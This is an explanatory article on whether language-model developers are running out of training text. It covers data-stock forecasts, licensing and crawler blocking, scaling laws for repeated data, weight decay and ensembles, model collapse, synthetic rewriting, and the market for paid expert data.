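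The 2024 forecast did well in its first year. Doubling Llama 3's training set of 15 trillion tokens gives 30 trillion for April 2025. That month, Meta announced Llama 4, which Epoch AI lists at 30 trillion tokens, and Alibaba released Qwen 3, trained on 36 trillion. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Qwen 3, the largest training sets grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of language datasets is higher, at 3.7 times a year, but it is based on models going back to 2010. If the largest datasets had grown that fast since Llama 3, they would have reached about 55 trillion tokens by April 2025.

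Epoch AI's figures count only unique data, according to Our World in Data (2026), which uses them. That may be why Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, although the model processed about 40 trillion. Llama 4 also trained on images and video, so not all of the 30 trillion tokens are text.

The largest number on Epoch AI's list is 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That would be half the stock of human text, but the number looks like an estimate based on computing power. Dividing the listed operations by six times the listed tokens gives 5.4 billion parameters, close to the number this model uses for each token. If some of the computing power went into reinforcement learning, the 150 trillion tokens include text the model wrote itself. A smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day is listed at only 23 trillion tokens.

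### What developers no longer publish

Epoch AI's list has no entries after August 2025 and does not include GPT-5 or any version of Claude. Developers of the most advanced models rarely say how much text they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review for policymakers, describes their openness about training data as limited and inconsistent.

Computing power gives a rough idea of how much text developers might be using. Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much computing power calls for about 41 trillion tokens, and overtraining by a factor of five would raise this to 91 trillion. The real number is probably lower, because xAI used part of the computing power for reinforcement learning. Still, a developer working on this scale could already have used a large share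 of the 100 trillion unique tokens.

In *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI expects that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that training data as a whole will not, because developers can also use images, video and text written by models. The 2024 estimate is still in circulation, and its range of 2026 to 2032 is repeated in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The race between large models enters its second half"), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (Yao, 2026).

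The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise considers continued growth in training data feasible until about 2030, but says it is unclear how much data will be available after that. It cites a forecast that by 2030 developers could train their largest models with 125 times as much computing power before shortages of energy, chips or data stopped them. By the square-root rule, those models would need about 11 times as much text. Starting from Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens, that is about 400 trillion, a little more than the central estimate of the stock.

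According to the same report, fivefold annual growth would multiply computing power by about 3,000 by 2030. That would require roughly 2,000 trillion tokens, twice the top of the estimated range. So text may be enough for the slower of these two paths but not for the faster one.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

The figure of 300 trillion tokens covers usable text on all subjects. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways a developer can run short of data.

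A shortage of quantity means that a developer has some text of a given kind, such as encyclopaedia articles, but not enough, so more of the same would solve the problem. Small languages already have this shortage, and the forecasts for 2026 to 2032 are about the same shortage in text overall.

A shortage of quality means text on the right subject exists but does not explain the subject well. The web has many pages about hard mathematics problems, for example, but far fewer complete solutions in which an expert explains every step. Collecting more forum posts would help less than finding or writing better explanations.

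A shortage of coverage means the text leaves out a skill altogether. Forethought's examples include operating factory machines and building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Companies keep the finished spreadsheet, but hardly anyone records the hours of choices and corrections that went into it. Doubling the size of the web would help little, because the new pages would leave out the same skills. Yao similarly complains that specialist knowledge in medicine, law and precision manufacturing is scarce in public text.

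Forethought argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. In its view, AI would have improved faster in 2025 with more internet text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning maintained the overall pace of progress. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much faster AI would have improved.

### Private text, speech and books

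People write far more in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They think this is unlikely to happen because it would seriously violate users' privacy, competing companies control the text, and much of it is probably lower quality than web pages.

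AI companies also receive text from their own users. ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. If the average prompt had 50 tokens (an invented number), that would be 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen 3's whole training set. But many prompts repeat the same requests, and some contain confidential material.

Transcribed speech is another possible source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens at 30 tokens per second, or about 12.5 billion hours. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces only about three tokens a second, so even if someone talked throughout every video, the transcripts would total about 140 trillion tokens. Filtering would remove much of that, so transcripts would help but would not delay a shortage for long.

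Books are usually better written than web text, but there are relatively few of them. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. At 100,000 tokens each, they would contain 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 3's training set.

Paying people to write more would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

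### Licences, courts and blocked crawlers

Developers also need permission, or at least a legal defence, to use much of the text that exists. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were signing deals for text from Reddit and news organisations. These licences give developers a steady supply of recent writing that they might otherwise lose, though they do not create new text.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco considered whether American copyright law allows companies to train models on books without permission. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use and that the company could scan printed books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. Vince Chhabria ruled in favour of Meta, largely because the authors suing it had offered little evidence that its models harmed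 the market for their books. He warned that other developers could lose similar cases. Neither decision binds other courts.

Website owners can also refuse access. OpenMined describes publishers who block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, because chatbots answer readers' questions without sending them to the original site. Some websites have gone offline under the load from crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that restrictions added over one year covered about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, but about 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Developers who already have older copies lose mainly new writing, while newcomers lose the older text as well.

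### Pages that models have written

Machine-written text makes the web larger without adding to the stock of human text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, according to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, compared with the 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens that people uploaded in 2024. Most of the models' output went to individual users and never reached a public page, but other companies' models were producing text too, and OpenAI's models have many more users now.

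Developers of translation software found machine-written text in their data years ago, when website owners began to publish machine translations and crawlers collected them as if people had written them. Filters can remove some of this text, but the better the machine writing is, the harder it is to recognise. Counts of web pages from before 2023 are therefore a better guide to the amount of human text than later counts.

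### Has the world reached "peak data"?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached peak data, meaning that the supply of training text has stopped growing in any useful way. Elon Musk went further and claimed in 2025 that AI had exhausted all human data.

The growth rates support Sutskever's claim of peak data. Web text grows by a few percent a year while demand doubles, and the easiest sources are already in use. Even OpenMined, which argues against the claim, accepts that no other public collection compares with Common Crawl. Site owners are also closing off some of the best pages.

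Musk's claim is hard to defend if he meant it literally. The largest training set that a developer has disclosed is about a third as large as the stock of usable web text, which is 100 trillion unique tokens, and developers have used almost no private text. A developer might well have used most of the good public text in English, but outsiders can't check this without the companies' figures.

OpenMined overstates the opposite case. It estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data and that more than 180 zettabytes remain. But all the text people have ever uploaded, 3,100 trillion tokens, would occupy about 12 petabytes, less than a ten-millionth of those 180 zettabytes. The rest must be mostly video, images, machine records and copies, and OpenMined does not show how much of it would improve a language model. The organisation also has an interest in the argument because it builds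 systems for sharing private data. Its stronger point is that hospital records, laboratory results and company documents contain knowledge missing from the web. They would help fill gaps in coverage even if they added few tokens.

If developers ran out of new text, they could still make progress by training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the improvement could be as large as that from using 100 times more computing power with unlimited text, after which making models larger would hardly help.

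## Getting more out of the same text

Developers who run short of new text can train a model on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues already count some of this repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens. How much more developers can repeat a text depends on when the model stops learning from it and starts memorising it.

### What happens when a model rereads its training set

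Each passage changes the model's parameters only slightly in one pass through the training text, so the model can still learn a lot from seeing it again. The next few passes therefore help almost as much as new text. After that, the model has learned most of the patterns that recur across many passages, and it can reduce its remaining error by memorising details that help it predict only one page, such as a phone number that appears nowhere else. The loss on the training text keeps falling, while the loss on new text levels off and then rises, which researchers call overfitting.

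In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured these stages with more than 400 models. They trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one with four passes over 44 billion tokens and the other with a single pass over 178 billion. The first model's final loss was only 0.5% higher, although it had seen a quarter as much distinct text.

To describe the results, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D':

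D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much new text.

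Under this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but can't make a model worse. In the experiments, however, some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this, and later researchers have tried to correct the formula.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as if it were new, then add a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version, the penalty is:

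P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model or halving the amount of text doubles the penalty. A more detailed version fits better, and in it each extra pass increases the penalty more than the one before.

This changes the advice on how to spend computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, but Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain computing budget, developers should use larger models and fewer passes. In one test with 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, they used each group's scaling law to choose a model size and number of passes, then trained both models. The model chosen with their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three passes. It reached a perplexity of 17.7, better than the 19.3 reached by the model chosen with the older law, which had 950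 million parameters and trained for seven passes.

They traced the disagreement to constants that the 2023 study had borrowed from the Chinchilla experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the study's own single-pass models, compared with 99% after refitting. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay, the penalty that made memorised answers fade in the grokking experiments, also limits overfitting. At every training step, it multiplies each parameter by a number slightly below 1. Training repeatedly reverses this shrinkage for patterns that occur in thousands of sentences, but it reinforces a detail from one page only once per pass through the data, and the detail's effect shrinks in between.

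Most developers use a weight decay of 0.1, a setting that goes back to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues tested whether this is enough when text is scarce. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit computing power. With the usual setting, loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

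For each model size, they then tuned the weight decay, the number of passes and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual value. At their learning rate of 0.001, this weight decay shrinks the parameters by 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. The best number of passes fell from 16 for the smaller models to 8 for the larger ones, which fits the advice from Lovelace and colleagues.

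With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling it roughly halves the first term, so the loss approaches 3.43 but never reaches it. Kim and colleagues judge a training method by this limit, called an asymptote, because it estimates the best result the method could achieve with unlimited computing power.

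Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay helped only when there was enough computing power to train on the same text several times or to train a much larger model. A value of 1.0 reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but it made models worse when they were trained on each text only once.

### Averaging the predictions of several models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, each trained separately on the same text with a different random starting point and a different order of passages. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the correct next token. Their errors are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, an average of 0.84. The ensemble assigns the average probability, 0.5, which has an error of 0.69. The models tend to learn the same real patterns but memorise different things, so averaging cancels some of their mistakes.

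Kim and colleagues combined three models with 300 million parameters each into an ensemble, which did better than they estimated a single infinitely large model would. They cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that may explain this. According to the theory, when several clues point to the right answer, a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones. The best large ensembles used models trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay, even though each model was worse alone.

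The table compares the methods at 200 million tokens. The last column shows how much more text the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, with the best model size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

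The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation from ensembles of up to five models at four sizes. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the comparison method would with 3.75 times as much text. This is still a substantial gain, because the comparison method already included rereading.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids most of that compute by training a single model on the ensemble's output. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Text generated by one model could even be used to train a better model of the same size, provided the mixture included the original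 text.

Their largest saving, 17.5 times, came from the ensemble trained on about 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a mathematics collection. These models had already been through ordinary pretraining, and stronger weight decay did not help them. On three mathematics tests, the average score rose in stages:

- The usual training method scored 30.6%.
- Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score to 34.5%.
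- Rereading the text raised it to 35.8%.
- Averaging eight models raised it to 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for the model trained on all 73 billion tokens.

The model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, so some of the 17.5-fold saving may come from better tuning.

Training repeatedly on good text can also work better than adding worse text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models with well-tuned weight decay learned more from several passes over a filtered collection than from a collection ten times as large that included the filtered text.

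### Do diffusion models learn more from scarce text?

To train a diffusion language model, software hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts them from the rest. The software hides different tokens each time a passage is repeated, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same text. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

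In 2025, two teams (Jinjie Ni and colleagues, and Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues) reported that diffusion models beat next-token models when both are trained repeatedly on the same limited text. However, their comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with stronger weight decay, training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens of text.

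| Weight decay | Next-token model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay helped both the next-token model and the diffusion model, and it removed the diffusion model's advantage. The diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's true loss, so the remaining difference does not show that next-token training is better. The results were similar at two other sizes, so most of the diffusion model's reported advantage probably came from overfitting in the next-token models.

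Hiding tokens still helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models on each passage twice, once in full and once with random tokens hidden. This adds computation during training but not when the finished model runs. For their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The largest gain on other tests was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give 50%.

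### The SoftQ law

Xu and colleagues also proposed a new scaling law, SoftQ, to capture the interaction between model size and data that the Chinchilla formula leaves out:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

The formula is based on the idea that a model learns common skills before rare ones. The model can learn only as many skills as its parameters can hold, and only those for which the text contains enough examples. Whichever limit is lower matters more, and r determines how sharply one limit takes over from the other. The formula has the same form as the one from Videau and colleagues, but it counts only unique tokens and assumes that researchers have tuned the training for each model.

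Xu and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to models trained on 100, 200 and 300 million tokens, then predicting the losses of models trained on 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

### The Slowrun contest

The largest claims come from Slowrun, an open contest run by the company Q Labs. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes the contest as an extreme version of training on limited data. In March 2026, Q Labs announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

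*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Q Labs and Princeton, compares each result with a set of reference models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Together, eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained for 32 passes, reached a loss of 3.048. The reference models needed about a billion tokens to reach the same loss.

But the reference is weak. Its best loss at 100 million tokens is 4.73, while one of the Slowrun models reached 3.80 after a single pass over the same amount of text. That is a 2.3-fold saving by the contest's own measure, before any rereading or averaging. Four passes with one model raise the saving to about fourfold. The tenfold saving therefore includes gains from a better model and training method, so it is not directly comparable with the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues measured against a tuned method.

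Mandal and colleagues then found a way to build an ensemble with less computing power. They save a copy of a model every two passes and raise the learning rate again after each copy, so that the next one differs. They also train each new copy to match the previous one's predictions, and use a little separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy. This method matched the eight models after 56 passes in total instead of 256. The saving was twelvefold at 256 passes and 12.9-fold at 960, so using almost four times the computing power added very little.

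### Would these savings hold for trillions of tokens?

The evidence for training on the same text a few times comes from the largest experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes on 44 billion unique tokens. The overfitting penalty is small when a model has far more training tokens than parameters. Judging by its token counts, Llama 4 Scout made an average of only 1.3 passes over its training text. Developers in that position could probably repeat their text several times with little loss, but Villalobos and colleagues have already counted this kind of repetition.

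The larger savings are much less certain. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the fivefold saving stays the same as the amount of text grows. But 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times their largest test. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that extra computing power became a poorer substitute for text as models and text collections grew. They tested rereading and paraphrasing, not ensembles, so both results may be right.

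The fitted laws also diverge quickly outside the range of the experiments. For an infinitely large model with strong weight decay, the curves from Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues predict losses that differ by about 0.4 at 200 million tokens. At a trillion tokens, they predict losses of about 2.1 and 1.25, respectively. The second is well below 1.69, the loss that the Chinchilla formula gives for an ideal predictor, so SoftQ is probably unreliable at that scale.

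The computing power required is a bigger obstacle. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models, each with seven parameters per unique token, and by their rule for ensembles each would make about 16 passes over the text. At the same proportions, ten times as much text requires models ten times as large, and so a hundred times as much computing power. An ensemble for 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^29 operations, some 1,500 times as many as Grok 4 took. If it still reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75, this would be equivalent to having 56 trillion tokens. Collecting more text would be far cheaper, since the web probably has about 100 trillion usable tokens.

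Ensembles are more promising for smaller collections of text. An ensemble for 4 billion tokens of mathematics or medicine would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the total used to train Grok 4. One for Tok Pisin would take very little computation. If a fivefold saving held for the language's 5.5 million tokens, training on them would be as effective as ordinary training on about 28 million, which may be enough for a model to learn much of the grammar.

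None of these methods lets models learn from text nearly as efficiently as people do. Slowrun's 100 million tokens are a little less than a 12-year-old has heard, but after 960 passes in total, the best ensemble correctly answered only 49% of a set of mostly four-choice grade-school science questions. Even if models needed a tenth as much text as they do now, they would still need roughly 10,000 times as much as people, instead of 100,000 times.

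## Training on text written by models and by paid experts

Developers can also enlarge a training set by having a language model write new text or by paying people to write it. Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. A model can produce trillions of tokens of it, but that model got its knowledge mostly from human text, so it isn't obvious what another model could learn from its output.

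### Where the new information comes from

The answer depends on how developers make the text.

| Method | What it can add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model rewrites existing pages | Clearer or more varied versions of what the pages contain | The rewriter adds mistakes |
| A stronger model writes text for a weaker one | Knowledge and skills that the weaker model lacks | The weaker model copies the stronger one's errors |
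| A model writes answers and developers keep those that pass a check | The results of the check | Many subjects have no reliable check |
| A model trains on its own kind of output, unchecked | No new facts about the world | Errors build up and rare material disappears |

Suppose a web page mentions in passing that a dam opened in 1936. Training on that page gives a model practice at predicting "1936" at the end of one sentence. If another model rewrites the page as a timeline and a list of questions and answers, training on the new text can give the first model practice at using the date in several ways, even though the rewrite adds no facts.

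Learning from a stronger model, or distillation, gives the weaker model knowledge it didn't have. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones, and Patel thinks distillation explains why. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that competitors can copy a model's data by collecting its answers but can't see its training tricks. But distillation can't explain how the leading model got ahead.

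Checking adds information because the checker can reject answers that the model rated highly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems works this way, and developers can use the same idea to make pretraining text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes taking about 3,000 mathematics problems, changing the numbers at random and recalculating the answers.

### How model collapse happens

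When each model trains only on the unchecked output of the one before, the models get worse over the generations, which researchers call model collapse. Sampling alone is enough to cause it, even if every model learns its training text perfectly.

Suppose a language has 200 rare words that each make up one thousandth of all text. A model whose word probabilities exactly match the language's frequencies writes 1,000 words, drawing each at random from those probabilities. The next model learns only from those 1,000 words and gives each word a probability equal to its share of them. It then writes 1,000 words for the model after that, and so on.

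Each rare word should appear once on average in a sample of 1,000 words, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. About 126 of the 200 words remain after one generation, 54 after five and 32 after ten. The remaining words become more common as others are lost, and after ten generations they are on average about six times as common as they should be. A larger sample would protect these words, but real language always has even rarer words and facts that appear only once or twice in a training set.

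The spread of a bell curve shrinks in a similar way. If each generation estimates the curve's average and variance from 100 samples of the previous curve, the variance rises in some generations and falls in others. These changes multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance typically shrinks by about 1% per generation and halves in about 70 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that it eventually shrinks to zero if the sample size stays fixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk, in which each generation takes a random step from where the last one ended. Larger samples make the steps smaller, while a biased way of fitting the model speeds up the collapse.

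The extreme outcome is a model that produces the same token every time, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

### Does keeping the real data prevent it?

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on those continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

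Generating the text with beam search probably made the collapse faster. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of choosing tokens at random, so it leaves out rare material from the start.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data when they collect new text. They trained small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss rose. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, it stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

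They also proved a limit on the error for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. By the tenth generation, the latest batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its random errors move the fit about a tenth as much as the first batch's did and add about a hundredth of the first model's squared error. Counting the first model's squared error as 1, the total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations follow. The table compares this with two ways of training without the real data, on the same scale.

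| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, growing each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data plus all synthetic data so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error is still bounded. But this result may not hold for every kind of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

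Later work is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one paper arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and another finding that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

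Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit, while strong model collapse means that the error stops falling, so both results can be true. If a fixed share of the training text is slightly wrong in a consistent way, adding more text reduces random error but does not reduce the consistent error, so the total settles above zero. That would matter to a developer paying for ever larger training runs. How much depends on how wrong the synthetic text is, and if only 0.1% of the training text is synthetic, the remaining error might be too small to notice.

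*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that when very simplified networks are repeatedly trained on generated data, successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset. We don't yet know whether this happens in realistic language models.

### What synthetic text gains in practice

Developers mostly use synthetic text for a single round and mix it with human text, which is far from the conditions that cause collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens to find good mixtures of the two kinds of text. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages or writing textbook chapters from keywords.

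- Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, provided there was plenty of data.
- Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text.
- Textbook chapters on their own were clearly worse. With one third textbooks, the mixture overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds it never did.

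Models did best when about 30% of their training text was rephrased. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but the textbook results resembled what theories of collapse predict. The reason may be that a model writing from a keyword falls back on its most common patterns, while a model rewriting a page has to follow what a person wrote.

Their comparison was with unfiltered web text, which is easy to beat. *BeyondWeb* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A model trained with the company's rewritten pages needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold reduction. The reduction was 2.7-fold when the baseline was Nvidia's synthetic collection. DatologyAI also started from better web pages, so some of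 the gain may come from filtering.

The same study found that short summaries of web pages worked as well as a large collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from packing information more densely, and less from the writing model's knowledge. Increasing the rewriter's size beyond 3 billion parameters hardly helped. Having a model continue existing pages was only a little better than repeating the pages.

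Neither study counted the computing power needed to write the text, but Roberts and colleagues did. They estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while rewriting takes four per parameter of the rewriter. If a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produces 32% of the training text, rewriting takes 21% as much computing power as training a new model of the same size, but only 1.6% as much as training one with 22 billion parameters. The best share of rewritten text therefore grows with the computing budget, from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in their largest.

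That largest run produced a 22-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte on 16 kinds of text. A similar model trained only on web pages had a loss of 1.061. The new model also beat the model that did the rewriting on 10 of the 16, with a tenth of the training computation. These results are evidence against Qin and colleagues' prediction that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

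Roberts and colleagues also tested rewriting when text is scarce. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web pages, had it rewrite the same pages, and trained a new model of the same size on both versions. The rewriter had seen only 1,000 rewritten documents from a stronger model, so it could pass on little outside knowledge. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the original pages alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% when the computing budget was equivalent to three passes over the text to 71% when it was equivalent to 24.

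Rewriting web pages helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection, possibly because its pages were already better. They also report that *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

PleIAs went furthest in replacing human text. It turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written-out reasoning, then trained a 600-million-parameter model only on that text. With equal computing power, the model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than models trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents. The comparison favours the synthetic text, though, because a much stronger model had supplied examples of how to reason and answer. On tests of broad web knowledge, the PleIAs model did much worse than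 Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on far more text.

### Can a model write what people have not recorded?

This weakness fits an objection from Anna Rogers, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), she argues that synthetic data can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. A model can write endless summaries to teach another model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them and the ways people use words have to keep coming from people. She rejects the comparison with chess, where a program can generate as many games as it needs. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, she adds that the world keeps changing and that much of language consists of rare cases that no collection fully covers.

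Her objection is strongest for facts and usage. If no text records an idiom in Tok Pisin, a model can't learn it by rewriting the little text that exists. Model collapse adds to the problem because rare usages disappear first.

It is weaker where something other than a person can supply the missing information. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody has written down, and an instrument can record a temperature that nobody has read. A model can also combine two recorded facts into a conclusion that no one has drawn. The form of the text matters too, since Roberts and colleagues improved their models mostly by changing how the same pages presented their content. But rewriting can't add information that the pages lack, such as the unrecorded choices behind a financial model.

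### Buying knowledge from experts

To fill such gaps, AI companies pay people who have the skills. They buy three main products:

- **Demonstrations** are examples of work done well, such as a lawyer's review of a company before a takeover, sometimes with the lawyer's reasoning.
- **Rubrics** are lists of points that a good answer should contain. Another model can use them to grade answers, which makes reinforcement learning possible for work with no single right answer.
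- **Practice environments** are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can attempt a task and software can check the result.

Experts also write problems that current models get wrong, but such problems are becoming difficult to write. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn by training AI") describes a mathematician who writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

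The best figures on this market come from Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In February 2026, it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider, as cited in Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Dagens PS later reported Mercor's own figures of over $4 million a day and a network of more than 100,000 people. Doctors could earn $110 to $250 an hour.

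The Information obtained a financial document showing revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Companies that build foundation models accounted for 91% of it, and by June revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). About two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At the June rate, that is $1.3 billion a year, which roughly matches the daily payments.

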